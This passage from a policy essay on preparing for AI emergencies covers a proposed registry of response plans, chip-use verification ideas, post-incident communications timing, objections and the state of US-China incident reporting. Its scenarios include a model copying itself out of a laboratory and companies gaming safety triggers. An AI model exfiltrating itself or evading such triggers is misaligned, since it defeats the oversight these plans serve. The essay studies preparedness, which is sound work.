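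Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans. A public authority would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but doesn't improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then find gaps between the plans. For example, a developer might expect its cloud provider to shut down a runaway model while the provider expects the developer to do it.

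To discourage empty promises, companies could post a bond that they would forfeit if they failed to act when a trigger they had set was met. Mengesha proposes keeping sensitive plans confidential.

Mengesha's argument rests partly on experiments in which players must together contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough. Mengesha concludes that organisations need to see one another's plans. That is plausible, but the players were uncertain about the threshold for disaster, and a registry would leave that uncertainty mostly in place.

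Mengesha thinks a global registry is unrealistic for now and would start within countries or between allies. The United States and China could still exchange a few plans, such as what each would do if a model stolen from the other appeared on its networks.

The Institute for Progress argues for preparing even though the danger is uncertain. It wants to create "option value", which means accepting a modest cost now to give leaders more choices later. Its 23 recommendations are meant to be cheap, or useful for other reasons, even if automated AI research turns out to be fairly safe.

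Many of the possible preparations concern verification. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on technical ways to check how others use AI chips. The institute proposes a consortium of government and industry to build test equipment and eventually a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. A prototype cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is little compared with what companies spend on AI.

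Its most interesting idea is a contest in which each team would get a small cluster of chips and sign a mock agreement about how to use it. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it. This would test devices against people with a real reason to cheat before two governments had to rely on those devices.

The institute also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and wants some of the center's staff to work inside frontier companies. It would use the talks with China to develop common guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to discuss which verification tools each side might accept. It worries that if governments have only crude checks when they want to slow AI down, they may have to stop it altogether.

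One part of the programme may undermine the rest. The institute wants tighter chip controls and other measures that could, in the best case, extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years, giving American companies more time for safety work. But the larger the lead, the more China would lose under a freeze, and the less reason it would have to help build the tools for one.

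### The first 72 hours, week and month

Some AI safety advocates also want a plan for the days straight after a shock. They would decide beforehand who will write the public explanation, who will brief politicians, which experts will support the explanation and which policy to ask for. Here is one way to schedule those jobs after the hospital attack:

| Period | Main jobs |
|---|---|
| First 72 hours | Explain what investigators know, brief officials and put independent experts in touch with journalists |
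| First week | Ask for one specific measure, such as a rule against sharing stolen weights, and answer the bad proposals that planners expected |
| First month | Contact officials in other countries and help turn the request into a legal text |

The advocates want to move quickly because they think the first plausible explanation of an incident tends to last. If newspapers spend two or three days describing one careless company, the public may never see a wider problem. The communications research the advocates cite supports only part of this argument.

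In experiments described in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Shanto Iyengar found that television news stories about individual cases generally made viewers more likely to blame individuals, while stories about broad trends led more of them to blame society or the government. Robert Entman (1991) found that American journalists presented the Soviet military's downing of an airliner in 1983 as a moral outrage, and the American military's downing of another in 1988 largely as a technical failure. Both studies show that framing matters, but neither shows that a frame becomes fixed within 72 hours.

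Research on how long framing effects last is less encouraging for the advocates. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010) gave people competing messages days or weeks apart. Most people put more weight on the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Those who had thought harder about the first message were more likely to stick with it. Politicians who have taken a public position may behave more like this group, so early briefings could matter more for them than for the public. For everyone else, repeating an explanation for months is probably more useful than being the first to give one.

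A fast explanation can also be wrong. A full account published within 72 hours of Hugging Face's disclosure would have come out before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. A first statement would be safer if it listed what was still unknown.

### Objections and replies

**States won't negotiate drafts they don't want.** The United States has little reason to spend months on the text of a cap it opposes, and China might see the exercise as a trap. People outside government can write the text instead, as MIRI has done, or smaller countries can start, as Micronesia and Mauritius did with HFCs. The test ban shows that a government may sign something close to a draft it once rejected. But states haven't bargained over a private text, so its core isn't settled in the sense Wilkinson and colleagues intend. Having one would save lawyers time, but it wouldn't reveal what China will accept.

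**Companies and governments can game triggers or dispute them.** A company could stop just below a threshold, or choose tests that were unlikely to set off the trigger. Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers because these limit their options. False alarms would also make people ignore the next alarm. Governments could reduce these problems by using several signs, having outsiders judge them, and making the first response an urgent meeting or inspection. Rivals could accept a meeting on weaker evidence than they would need for a shutdown, but a meeting wouldn't stop any AI work.

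A trigger with a clear yes-or-no test might help officials notice a change in AI that they would get used to under steady monitoring. In a study of climate change, Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2025) found that people judged its impact to be greater when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed temperatures.

**Preparation can become an excuse for delay.** Politicians could point to a prepared draft while companies carried on as before. Mengesha accepts that organisations may file plans they can't or won't carry out, and may mistake the filing for readiness. A well-known index ranked the United States first in the world for pandemic preparedness in 2019, but COVID-19 went on to kill more than a million Americans.

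Mengesha replies that an imperfect system built now is better than a perfect one built later, because people learn from using it. That holds only if the imperfect system doesn't become a substitute for a stronger one. Unannounced drills would help by showing which plans work. People who want a halt today need most of the same things, including standby laws, inspectors and a way to count chips, so they lose little by supporting preparation as long as they keep arguing for the halt.

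### What is ready in December 2026?

The incident channel is the furthest along of the preparations between the United States and China, but it isn't known to be working. On 10 November Bessent still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Huxiu reported in late September that China had not said who would run its end. The two sides had also not settled who would decide whether an incident seriously threatened national security, or whether each could set its own reporting threshold.

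Reporting by companies is more advanced. The EU, China, California and New York all have rules, though these differ in what they cover. Two bills in Congress would add federal reporting duties that also cover models companies use only internally. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

No government has published a draft limit on frontier training, and Washington and Beijing have announced no shared triggers.
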